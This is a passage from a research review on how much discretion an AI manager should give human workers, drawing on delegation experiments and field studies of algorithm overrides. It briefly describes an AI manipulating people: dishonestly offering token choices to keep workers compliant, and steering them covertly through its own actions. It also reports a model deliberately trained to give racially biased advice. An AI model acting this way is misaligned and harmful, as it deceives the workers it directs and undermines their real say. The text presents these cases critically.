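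Players without authority made less effort than the theory predicted. Between 30% and 50% of them, depending on the version, chose zero effort, which was almost always a mistake. An effort of 5 cost about 0.06 points, and for a worker in one of the versions that favoured delegation it was worth about 0.8 points if the principal behaved as predicted. Players with authority made more effort than predicted. Handing over a decision may therefore increase a worker's initiative by more than Aghion and Tirole's model suggests, although in most versions a majority of players without authority still made some effort.

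An AI has no obvious reason to share a principal's dislike of being overruled. But if developers train it to imitate how human managers assign work, it may still learn their resulting habit of keeping decisions they should delegate.

### What a decision right is worth to people

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value keeping a decision. Participants acting as principals could choose a project and an effort level themselves or delegate both choices to another person. Each principal stated the lowest effort from the other person for which they would delegate. That answer identified two gambles that the principal considered equally good, one from keeping the decision and one from delegating it.

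Later, the principals put a cash value on the same two gambles, with no decision right attached. On average, they valued the gamble from delegating about 17% more, whereas the two values would have matched if they had cared only about money. They had been willing to give up that much to keep the decision. A large majority placed some value on the right itself, beyond what it could earn them.

The 17% figure can't be applied directly to a café. These principals decided for another person as well as for themselves, so some of the value may have come from having power over somebody, which choosing the number of sandwiches doesn't offer. They also made a choice about money in a single session. Still, the experiment gives some behavioural evidence for counting the worker's side in the delegation calculation.

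### Directive and empowering team leaders

The games described so far give people a choice but almost nothing to learn. Lorinkova, Pearsall and Sims (2013) formed 60 teams of five undergraduates, who had to work out together how to play a complicated military strategy game on computers. Team members had different roles, such as gathering intelligence. Each team had to check how accurate its intelligence was, cross the battlefield safely and destroy enemy targets.

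Half of the teams had a directive leader, who gave clear directions and explicit feedback. The other half had an empowering leader, who encouraged members to take ownership of the task and find their own ways of working together. *When is it better to be a directive or an empowering leader?* (Fradera, 2013) reports that the researchers picked as leaders the people who scored highest on each style in a questionnaire. The leaders then had 30 minutes of training, which included role play and a clip from the film *Apollo 13*, and received a short speech to give and a sheet of suitable advice.

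The teams played ten rounds. Directive teams did better in the first five. Empowered teams improved faster in the last five, and by the end the two groups performed about equally well. Since the empowered teams only caught up, the directive teams probably achieved more over the whole session.

Lorinkova and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to what the empowered teams learned early on. Without a leader directing them, team members had to find out what their teammates could do and who needed which information. This slowed them down at first but helped them coordinate later. Empowered teams also felt more in control, and in a separate task at the end they described their teammates' abilities and priorities more accurately. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, the effect of leadership style was no longer detectable. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it,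 because they didn't assign teams to learn more or less. A team that was improving for another reason might also have coordinated better and felt more in control.

A three-hour session can't show whether the empowered teams would eventually have overtaken the others. It also has no staff turnover, wages or customers, and Fradera notes that real teams take far longer to mature. The researchers chose leaders for their existing style, so the directive and empowering leaders may also have differed in other ways, such as confidence or warmth.

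*Directive versus empowering leadership* reports a field experiment in the United Arab Emirates in which customers rated work units on their core tasks and their initiative. Both styles of leadership improved performance on core tasks, but overall only empowering leadership increased initiative. Directive leadership also increased initiative in units that were highly satisfied with their leaders. Clear orders may therefore do less harm to initiative when people like the manager who gives them.

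### Timing and tone

The results on teams suggest that an AI should consider how long it will work with someone. Letting the new café worker choose the number loses 136 points each morning, compared with 100 for a fixed order. Suppose that after 20 mornings of choosing freely, the worker has learned enough to reduce the loss to 52. By then the AI has lost 20 × 36 = 720 more points than it would have with a fixed order. It gains 48 points every morning afterwards, so it makes up the difference in 15 more mornings. Letting the worker learn therefore makes sense if they will stay for a year, but not if they were hired for one errand.

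Lorinkova and colleagues' results suggest a risk in giving tight orders at first and loosening them later. In their account, the later gains came from working things out during the slow early rounds, and teams may not get those gains "without first suffering the initial performance delays". The experiment had no group that switched styles, so it can't show how much a team would lose by starting with orders. An AI could avoid some of the early losses by leaving choices open on quiet mornings, when mistakes do little harm, and giving a new worker fixed numbers for the busiest days.

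The hidden-costs experiments suggest avoiding minimums far below what people already do. "Make at least 10 sandwiches" adds nothing for a worker who normally makes 40, and it implies that the AI expects them to slack off. If the AI needs a minimum, it should explain why: "Please have at least 30 ready by noon, because the school has already paid for 30." This instruction is tighter, but it gives a legitimate reason for the limit. The experiments support the general point about legitimacy, but they didn't test these wordings.

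### Whether people will react the same way to a machine

A person might resent a minimum because it implies distrust, or because it takes away a choice. If distrust is the main reason, people should resent the minimum less when a machine imposes it, at least if they don't think the machine has formed an opinion of them. If losing the choice is the main reason, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a machine imposes it.

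Most of the evidence from games suggests that workers give less under control because they take it as a sign of distrust. In another version of Falk and Kosfeld's game, workers gave more when the rules set a minimum of 10 than when a principal chose to impose the same minimum. Other researchers found that control was more profitable for the principal when a neutral third party decided whether to impose it. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* likewise found smaller hidden costs when control came through impersonal rules.

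By the same reasoning, we should expect people to give a machine less credit for leaving them free. In an experiment that Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite, workers tried harder when the principal chose not to control them than when a neutral third party made that choice. Workers may see the freedom a manager gives them as a sign of trust and want to repay it, but may see the same freedom as just a setting when software gives it.

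Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had an algorithm decide at random whether to impose the minimum. The algorithm's minimums had no detectable effect on performance. Workers said they were equally motivated with and without them, whereas a human's minimum lowered their stated motivation from 4.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. But workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to trust the human principal with any money afterwards, and this didn't clearly depend on whether the human or the algorithm had imposed it. An employer may therefore lose some trust even when software imposes the minimum.

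A random algorithm is also a poor stand-in for an AI manager that talks to people and remembers what they did. If the AI tightens one worker's instructions the morning after that worker wasted 20 sandwiches, the worker has good reason to see the change as a judgement and may also assume that the owner asked for it. An AI can reduce resentment by applying the same limits to everyone in the same role, but it then loses some of the benefit of basing each person's discretion on their record.

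## Experiments in which an AI directs or advises people

In most of the laboratory experiments on control, a human gave the instructions, but researchers have also used algorithms, robots and chatbots. In one of these experiments, researchers tested whether people decide differently when an AI tells them what to do than when it only tells them what it has noticed. They kept the AI's conclusion the same and changed only its wording.

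### Recommending an action or flagging a fact

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to imaginary mental health emergencies. Each participant read eight summaries of crisis hotline calls about men and, for each, chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

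Some participants received no AI advice. The rest saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and the other suggested it equally often for all groups. The advice came either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

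Without advice, participants showed no detectable bias. With recommendations from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for Caucasian men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the odds were 55% and 72% higher, respectively. With flags from the same model, neither group showed a detectable bias.

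The table shows how much a recommendation to call the police, or a flag, multiplied the odds that people called them. A value of 1 means no effect.

| What participants saw | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from the unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation from the biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag from the unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag from the biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

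If a clinician would otherwise call the police for 40% of these men, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to about 65%, and one of 1.57 to about 51%.

Participants were free to ignore the AI with either wording, but they used that freedom much less when the AI named an action.

The evidence that people followed flags less is stronger than the evidence that flags removed the bias. For African-American men, the uncertainty ranges for recommendations and flags overlap in both groups. Participants who received recommendations saw a message on every call, suggesting either the police or medical help, while those who received flags saw one only when the model found a risk. This may explain some of the difference. Because Adam and colleagues measured bias rather than whether each decision was correct, the experiment can't show which wording led to better decisions overall.

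A flag can still steer people. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that an AI that only describes a situation leaves value judgements to the person, but that its descriptions still reflect values. The hotline's AI flagged the risk of violence from the caller, but it could also have flagged the risk that police officers might pose to a man who wasn't violent.

In the café, "Rain is forecast from 11" is a flag and "Make 25 sandwiches" is a recommendation. The flag leaves the worker to weigh the rain against whatever else they can see. But an AI that mentions only reasons to make fewer sandwiches still pushes the worker toward making fewer.

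### Over-reliance and the reasons an AI gives

People over-rely on an AI when they follow its incorrect advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. With "cognitive forcing", people have to give their own answer before they see the AI's. With "evaluative AI", the system gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

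Recent experiments suggest that having a language model explain an AI's advice often doesn't help people spot mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding a language model's explanation increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so average accuracy didn't improve. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found no significant change in accuracy or reliance when people received a language model's analysis along with the AI's advice.

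The benefit of an AI's explanations seems to depend on the type of task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments with visual puzzles and logic problems from the American law school admission test. On the logic problems, explanations from a language model led to higher accuracy than any other condition, including explanations by human experts. On the visual puzzles, they didn't improve accuracy beyond showing the AI's answer alone. This may be because readers can check a verbal argument step by step but can't easily check a verbal description of a visual pattern.

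If so, an AI should give reasons that the worker can check. A worker can test "I expect rain by 11" by looking at the sky, but can't test "My model predicts low demand". People may not check a reason even when they can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a 2025 experiment in which people over-relied less on a language model's answers when the answers listed sources, although they clicked on any source only 22–28% of the time.

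These experiments varied the reasons for the advice more than how directive it was. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an earlier experiment that came closer to testing directiveness. In it, people made decisions about nutrition. Those who got an AI's explanations without a recommendation learned more than those who had no AI, and they thought harder about the AI's output than those who also got a recommendation. An AI that is meant to help its workers improve therefore has a reason to leave out its own answer sometimes.

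### Letting a robot assign the work

People don't always want to make the decisions themselves. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, tested this with 24 people who each built a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. For each of the job's eight parts, someone had to fetch and check a kit, and someone had to assemble it. The three workers shared two fetching stations and had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

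Each participant tried three arrangements, in varying order. The robot always decided the sequence of tasks, so the arrangements differed only in how tasks were assigned.

| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The robot assigned everything | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |
| The participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
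| The participant assigned everything | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer choosing their own tasks. One participant said that planning for three workers "was a headache for me". A few disagreed, and one wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

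The robot had a large advantage because the schedule was hard to calculate and it already had data on how long each person spent on each kit, so participants had little local information to add. Under the basic rule for delegation, the robot would also make this decision. But the experiment was only about who did which task, so it can't show whether people would have liked the robot to tell them how to put the bricks together.

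Participants who chose their own tasks also gave themselves about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. This didn't happen in a second experiment, where a human took the robot's role. People may have trusted the robot less to do its share, or not known how best to use it.

In a more recent experiment, people could influence a robot's plan without having to do the planning themselves. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people assembled pictures with a robot that decided who placed which piece. In one condition, a language model turned people's spoken requests into priorities for the robot. In the other, the robot assigned pieces mainly by their distance from the person's hand. Nearly everyone in the second condition felt forced to take particular pieces, while people who could make requests felt freer and more engaged.

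Everyone who could make requests knew that the requests influenced the robot. In the other condition, only 31% correctly identified what the robot based its decisions on. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of being able to make requests from the benefit of understanding the robot's decisions.

The two experiments are compatible if people dislike the effort of planning but still want the plan to reflect their preferences. A café worker might be glad to leave the rota to the AI, as long as they can say, "My back hurts, so could someone else do the deliveries today?"

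### Guidance through the AI's own behaviour

An AI can also influence people without instructing them. In *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2021) tested this with 100 adults in Japan, who played a chasing game in a maze. Each player and an AI partner had to trap one of two targets by approaching it from both sides. One target was often a bad choice, for example because it could escape down a side passage, but players found this hard to judge quickly.

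Each person played with three kinds of partner. The supportive partner tried to work out which target the player wanted and helped to catch it. The explicit partner showed the player which target was best. The implicit partner also knew the best target, but it only moved so that its own aim was easy to guess, even if that meant a detour. It assumed that the player would watch it, infer its target, and change plans.

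Players with either guiding partner caught the best target much more often than players with the supportive one. Implicit and explicit guidance did not differ significantly in this respect, but players felt they had more of the initiative when the guidance was implicit.

People can feel in charge without having discretion. The AI knew the best target and players had no information of their own to contribute, so the implicit partner succeeded by getting people to pursue the target it had already chosen. Players did not report finding the implicit partner's target easier to identify than the supportive partner's, so they may have followed the implicit partner without realising that it was guiding them.

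Suppose the café's AI orders exactly 40 rolls and tells the worker to make as many sandwiches as they like. The worker may feel free, but the AI has already set the limit by ordering that much bread. The worker may not notice this limit and so may not question it, as they could a direct instruction. An AI that guides people this way should tell them what it is doing and why, even if they then feel less in charge.

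The AI's intentions were also unusually easy to read in the game, because it had only two targets and a few paths. In a café, a worker who sees 40 rolls might think the number was planned, was a mistake, or was all the baker had left.

### Algorithms that people can adjust

Discretion can also make people more willing to accept an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted the percentiles of 20 high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model instead of their own judgement, but knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

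When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or not use them at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when people could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 predictions. People who could make changes made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model.

The size of the change people were allowed to make hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. Those with a limit of 2 changed the predictions by only 1.3 percentiles on average. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to believe it was better than they were, and more likely to use an algorithm again.

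The participants had the same nine facts as the model, so none of them had local information that would justify a large change. Letting people make a small adjustment was enough to get them to use a model that was better than they were. In the café, "Make 40, give or take two" might make the worker happier with the AI's number, but it wouldn't let them make enough when the coach arrives with 30 passengers.

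An AI could also learn that a token choice makes people satisfied and compliant, and dishonestly offer choices that never affect anything important. Such choices would serve neither of the two reasons for leaving a choice open, since the worker couldn't improve the result or have a real say.

One group in the first experiment saw the model's prediction before making their own and could change it freely. Their predictions differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average. The difference was about 19 percentiles for people who had to accept or reject the model as a whole and who made their own predictions without seeing the model's. Seeing a number first can therefore influence people even when they are free to change it. An AI that needs an independent estimate from the worker should ask for it before giving its own.

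### Evidence in favour of more structure

Some people respond well to an AI that gives detailed directions. In a 2024 experiment, Lai and Rau had 80 participants carry out quality inspections under a human leader and an AI leader working together. The researchers varied how much the AI spelled out tasks and methods, which leadership research calls structure, and how much concern the human leader showed for people, which it calls consideration. Each of the four combinations had 20 participants.

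More structure from the AI raised job satisfaction, engagement and trust in the leader, but participants worked about 6.8% faster with less structure. The best combination overall was a considerate human leader with a high-structure AI. With that combination, 30% of participants (about six people) used inspection methods the AI had not suggested.

These results suggest that people don't always prefer loose instructions. But some participants departed from the AI's methods, so detailed directions can still leave people free to do something else. The considerate human leader may also have made the AI's directions easier to accept, and many workers with an AI manager won't also have a leader like that.

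Changing an AI's manner has had less consistent effects. CORDIS's *AI in the Lead?* reports on a European Union research project that ran experiments with more than 1,500 participants and included chatbots that led people in either a charismatic or a supportive style. People recognised the charisma, but its effects on motivation and performance were mixed. The supportive style produced more positive feelings in some settings, especially in short, simple tasks. It had little effect on performance, and some people felt they did worse under the AI. The styles differed in tone rather than in how much they left people to decide, so the project is only indirect evidence about discretion.

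### Satisfaction in short tasks

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether an AI treats people well. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), people spent three ten-minute rounds making an iron pickaxe on a computer while a manager watched, scored their work and set their pay. AI managers gave harsher scores than human managers and paid 40% less, but workers stayed motivated. Workers may likewise accept unnecessarily tight instructions from an AI without complaint.

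These experiments were also short. Each round of the Lego experiment took about 15 minutes, including the planning, and the first experiment on test scores took 20. Almost anyone can put up with a robot assigning every task for that long, and may even enjoy the rest from planning. Nobody in these studies had to do the same job the next day, answer to a regular customer or worry about losing shifts. Experiments this short can't show whether an arrangement that feels easy at first leads to boredom, strain or a loss of skill, whereas the health research on job control followed people for years.

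*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024 in which people worked with AI agents. It found far more research on assigning roles and coordinating work than on how teams develop over the long term. CORDIS calls for tests in real workplaces over longer periods.

An experiment with eight hotline calls gives a person little chance to form a habit of asking an AI what to do. Records of ordinary chatbot use give some idea of what such short experiments miss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI gave people numbered plans, deadlines, messages to copy and send, and commands such as "do this NOW". Some ran to more than 150 exchanges, across work, relationships and family life. Users often accepted the AI's scripts with little change, reported back and asked what to do next, although they occasionally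 objected. Many of them had asked for this kind of direction, so the conversations can't show that directive advice made people dependent.

### Novices and people short of time

An experienced person may need only a fact, while a beginner may also need to be told what to do about it. In the hotline experiment, clinicians made some use of flags from the unbiased model, but non-experts showed no detectable response to them. Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians are more familiar with decision support. But expertise didn't protect clinicians from the biased recommendations.

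For the café, this suggests telling an experienced worker, "Rain is forecast from 11, and we have no bookings." A new worker may not know how to use that, and would get more from "Start with 25 sandwiches, because rain is forecast and usually cuts sales by about 15. Make more if it stays dry." The second message gives a number and explains how the AI reached it, so the worker can learn to make the adjustment. Once the worker can do that alone, the AI can send only the forecast. The hotline experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to test such a change.

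Time pressure also favours a recommendation when the answer takes people a long time to work out. Participants in the Lego experiment needed more than five minutes to assign all the tasks, while the robot needed 30 seconds. If a delivery fails at 11:50, the café's AI should name the best alternative supplier instead of listing arguments for and against six of them, and let the worker choose another if they know that shop is closed.

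Information can still be better than a recommendation in a medical emergency, if the AI keeps it short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* argues that clinicians in emergencies have to interpret many sources quickly, and that a good synthesis could help them without the loss of agency that recommendations can cause. "Blood pressure has fallen for ten minutes" takes no longer to read than an instruction to give a drug, and a clinician who knows that the cuff has slipped can disregard the reading. The hotline experiment doesn't settle how people respond under time pressure. Its stories were about emergencies, but the researchers didn't vary how long participants had to decide.

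### Whether discretion moves blame onto workers

Leaving choices to people could harm them if they then get the blame for an AI's mistakes. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, on how people divide responsibility. Participants read about a bank team that processed loan applications, made up of a human and either an AI or a second human. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused it.

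Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the human 7 to 14 more points when the other member was an AI. They did so whether they imagined themselves in the team or judged somebody else, and the effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial information.

In the first experiment, participants assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI they worked with, and a larger share to a colleague. They gave themselves 48 points when they worked with an AI and 41 when they worked with a colleague.

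Perceived autonomy may explain part of the effect. In one experiment, participants rated the human member as more autonomous alongside an AI than alongside another human. Statistically, this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility shifted. How much of a mind the AI seemed to have didn't explain the shift. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so they can't be sure that it caused people to assign more responsibility. They also never varied how much freedom the bank gave the employee, so the experiments don't test whether looser instructions attract more blame, although Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation implies that they would. All the cases were imaginary, so participants' judgments had no real consequences for anyone's job or pay.

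Tight instructions may not protect people from blame either. Participants assigned extra responsibility to the human in these stories even though nothing indicated that the human had made the decision. Lee and colleagues also interviewed workers who had to answer for decisions that an AI had made. If people assume that a human working with an AI is in charge, taking away the worker's choices could leave the worker blamed for mistakes they could not avoid.

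A better answer to the objection is to give people the information and time they need to use their discretion. A café worker who chooses the number of sandwiches should know the AI's forecast and what the forecast leaves out. If the AI sends "Use your judgement" at 11:25 for a lunch that starts at 11:30, the worker is responsible for a decision they hardly have time to make.

The worker also needs the authority to act, including the freedom to disagree with the AI without penalty. In the management cases that Lee and colleagues studied, workers faced consequences for departing from the AI's output. They had fewer chances to question a decision or negotiate an exception once the AI took over part of the human manager's role, and managers saw non-compliance as disrupting other people's work. A directive that allows departures therefore needs to name someone who can settle such conflicts, and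 the worker needs a way to reach that person.

Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations state who can override an AI, which of its outputs are mandatory and how to refer a decision to someone else. They also want a record of what the AI recommended. If the café's sandwiches ran out, the owner could then see that the AI had forecast 40 without information about the coach, and that the worker was allowed to spend £80 on ingredients. The record should also include the AI's exact wording and any penalties for departing from it, so that nobody can later describe an order as advice.

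## Field studies of workers who may override an algorithm

Companies that let staff override software often record what the software recommended, what people did instead and how it turned out. These records come from real jobs, but they are hard to interpret because people don't override at random.

Suppose a café worker overrides the AI's number mostly on unusual mornings, such as when a fridge fails. Those mornings would go badly whoever chose the number, so comparing them with ordinary mornings would make the worker's judgement look worse than it is. A fair test would compare each override with what would have happened on the same morning under the AI's number. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can estimate it by randomly choosing which workers may override the algorithm, or which cases the algorithm decides.

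The basic rule for delegation suggests these studies should find that overrides help when the worker knows something the system doesn't, and hurt when they come from habit, convenience or overconfidence.

### Hiring against a test's advice

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked.

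Different locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. Length of stay matters to these firms because they pay for weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues then examined the choices of 445 managers. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while someone with a higher rating went unhired. On average, managers made about 22% of the exceptions possible with their applicants. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. The test also helped less at locations that made many exceptions. The gain from testing fell from about 25% to about 9% at locations whose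 exception rate was one standard deviation above average.

Nobody randomly assigned managers to make exceptions, so other differences between them could explain part of this. The data also left out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have ignored the test. The result held, however, in months with at least as many green applicants as jobs. The researchers also followed applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red one did. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

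The managers could have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, but the output figures, available for about a quarter of the hires, give no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers. Many exceptions were therefore probably biased or mistaken. The study can't separate the two, which matters to an employer because feedback can correct an error, while a manager who simply prefers a certain kind of person needs different incentives or less freedom. These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they may never have learned how their exceptions turned out, whereas a café worker who makes too many sandwiches sees them thrown away the same evening.

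It doesn't follow that the firms should have hired strictly by the test, because none of them tried that, and managers who had both the test and their discretion did better than managers had done without the test. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limits on discretion could demoralise managers and would do harm where a manager has better information. They also think managers' impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or teamwork.

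INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* describes a randomised experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery delivery company Instacart. Shoppers who received AI recommendations about routes and product locations were more productive than those who didn't, and experience played a large part in who benefited. The experiment shows that giving people recommendations is useful, but it can't show whether shoppers judged well when to ignore them.

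### Doctors who reorder their queue

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, often work through a queue on a screen. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues analysed 2.4 million scans read by doctors who could depart from the queue's order. The doctors tended to pick scans similar to the one they had just read, or scans they expected to finish quickly.

Scans arrived in doctors' queues at random, so chance determined whether a queue contained a quick scan or one similar to the last one read. Doctors departed from the order more often when their queue contained such a scan. The researchers used this random variation to estimate the effect of departing from the order separately from the effects of slow doctors and difficult scans.

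Departing from the order increased doctors' reading time by 13%, according to the trade publication Health Imaging. It also reports that keeping to the order could have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3%. The slowdown depended somewhat on the type of departure. In the supplementary estimates of Ibanez and colleagues, jumping to the quickest scan added about 5% to reading time compared with other departures, even after adjusting for the type of scan. The next scan also took about 3% longer. Jumping to a scan like the previous one saved nearly 3% compared with other departures, which recovered only part of the time lost by departing from the order.

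Doctors seem to choose short scans for convenience. Finishing one feels like progress, but finding it means searching the queue, and the long scans are still there afterwards. *Discretionary Task Ordering* reports that doctors departed from the order more as they gained experience, although each departure then slowed them down less. These are losses of speed, though, and a doctor who moves a worrying scan to the front may help a patient while slowing down the queue.

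*What's in a Queue?* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which workers who did easy jobs first performed worse, partly because less careful workers were more likely to choose that order. Locking workers into the ordering rule they had chosen made no difference to their performance. An AI that notices its fastest and most accurate workers all follow the list shouldn't assume that forcing the others to follow it will make them as fast and accurate.

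### Shop stock and vending machines

The results are more favourable to people when a system has little history to learn from. For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software recommended which parts to remove from which shops, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each part in the experiment, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of shops and the merchants in the rest.

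Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But they increased it for parts whose sales were still growing, and reduced it for mature parts and parts in decline. Software that learns from past sales has little data when a part is new, while a merchant may know that a car model has become popular and will soon need repairs. For an old part, the sales record contains most of the relevant information, and a merchant who keeps stocking it may just be reluctant to drop a familiar product. These explanations are plausible guesses, because the experiment measured the merchants' profits rather than their reasons.

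The merchants' advantage on each growing part was roughly three times the software's advantage on each older part, but the merchants still lost overall because so many more of the parts were old. A retailer that looked only at the 5.77% might have banned all overrides, including the profitable ones.

According to *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by selectively overriding a model when it had little past data or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when responding to pressure from other people or to badly designed incentives. Habit also seems to matter. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes shop managers who kept delaying orders that an algorithm recommended and rushing to order when it recommended nothing.

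*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how much freedom to give workers to override an algorithm. It involved 553 workers at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI decides how much of each product to restock. One group couldn't override the AI, a second could override it freely, and a third could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine each time.

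| Group | Inventory, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

Limiting workers to two reductions preserved about two-thirds of the saving in stock without the loss of sales. Zhao and colleagues found that workers with the limit chose better products to override. They had to pick the two changes they were surest about, which ruled out many doubtful ones. Reducing an order also leaves a worker with less to carry, so some of the reductions made without the limit may have been for convenience.

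The gains from the limit were largest among experienced workers, for products on which workers had stronger incentives, and for products with growing sales. In terms of the basic rule, experience reduces the worker's errors, incentives reduce the difference in aims, and a new product raises the uncertainty that the AI can't resolve. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a policy that adapts the limit to each worker, which raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. Nobody has tried this policy on real machines.

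Limiting how many numbers people can change has different effects from limiting how far they can change each one. The café's cap of 53 sandwiches would stop the worker from making enough for an unexpected coach party. "Change any two of today's quantities by as much as you think right" would let the worker make 70 sandwiches, while discouraging small adjustments to everything on the list. That instruction would still fail on a day when a street festival changed demand for every product, so the worker would need a way to ask for more changes.

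### Packers who choose a different box

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. In a slide presentation about the study, Imdahl adds that about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box and that packing time was about 50% longer. Some of the extra time may arise because awkward items are slow to pack in any box.

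Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has a better solution because they have information that the algorithm lacks, such as that an item is bulkier than the database shows. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. For example, the items might fit the small box, but only in an arrangement that takes several attempts to get right.

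The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than forbidding either kind of override. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the model picked out, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and reduced average packing time by 4.5%.

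The departures therefore contained useful information, even though they slowed the work down, and some of it was about the workers rather than the items. An instruction that only a very patient packer can follow is a bad instruction, and the algorithm could detect such instructions only through the packers who didn't follow them. An AI that treats every departure as disobedience would discard this information.

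A system that learns from workers' departures by predicting what they will do and then recommending it can adopt their bad habits as well as their knowledge. If packers chose large boxes because they are easier to pack, the new algorithm would use more cardboard. Packing times and switching rates aren't enough to tell whether that was worthwhile, so someone has to compare the time saved with the cost of the extra space.

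Asking a person how much they would adjust a forecast can be more useful than asking for their own forecast. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes research on predicting how long surgery will take, in which the best approach was to give the algorithm the size of the human's adjustment. A surgeon's forecast of 140 minutes mixes facts already on file with whatever the surgeon has noticed about this patient, while "twenty minutes longer than usual" isolates what the surgeon has noticed. If that surgeon's adjustments turn out to be about twice as large as they should be, the algorithm can learn to halve them.

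The café's AI could do the same with "15 more than you said, because the market is on". After a few markets, it could adjust for them itself. The worker would then have less reason to override it on market days, but would still be the first to notice the next thing the AI had no information about.

### Judges and child-welfare staff

Retail and warehouse work have fairly clear measures of success. In courts and social services, people disagree more about what a good decision is, and a wrong one can do much more harm.

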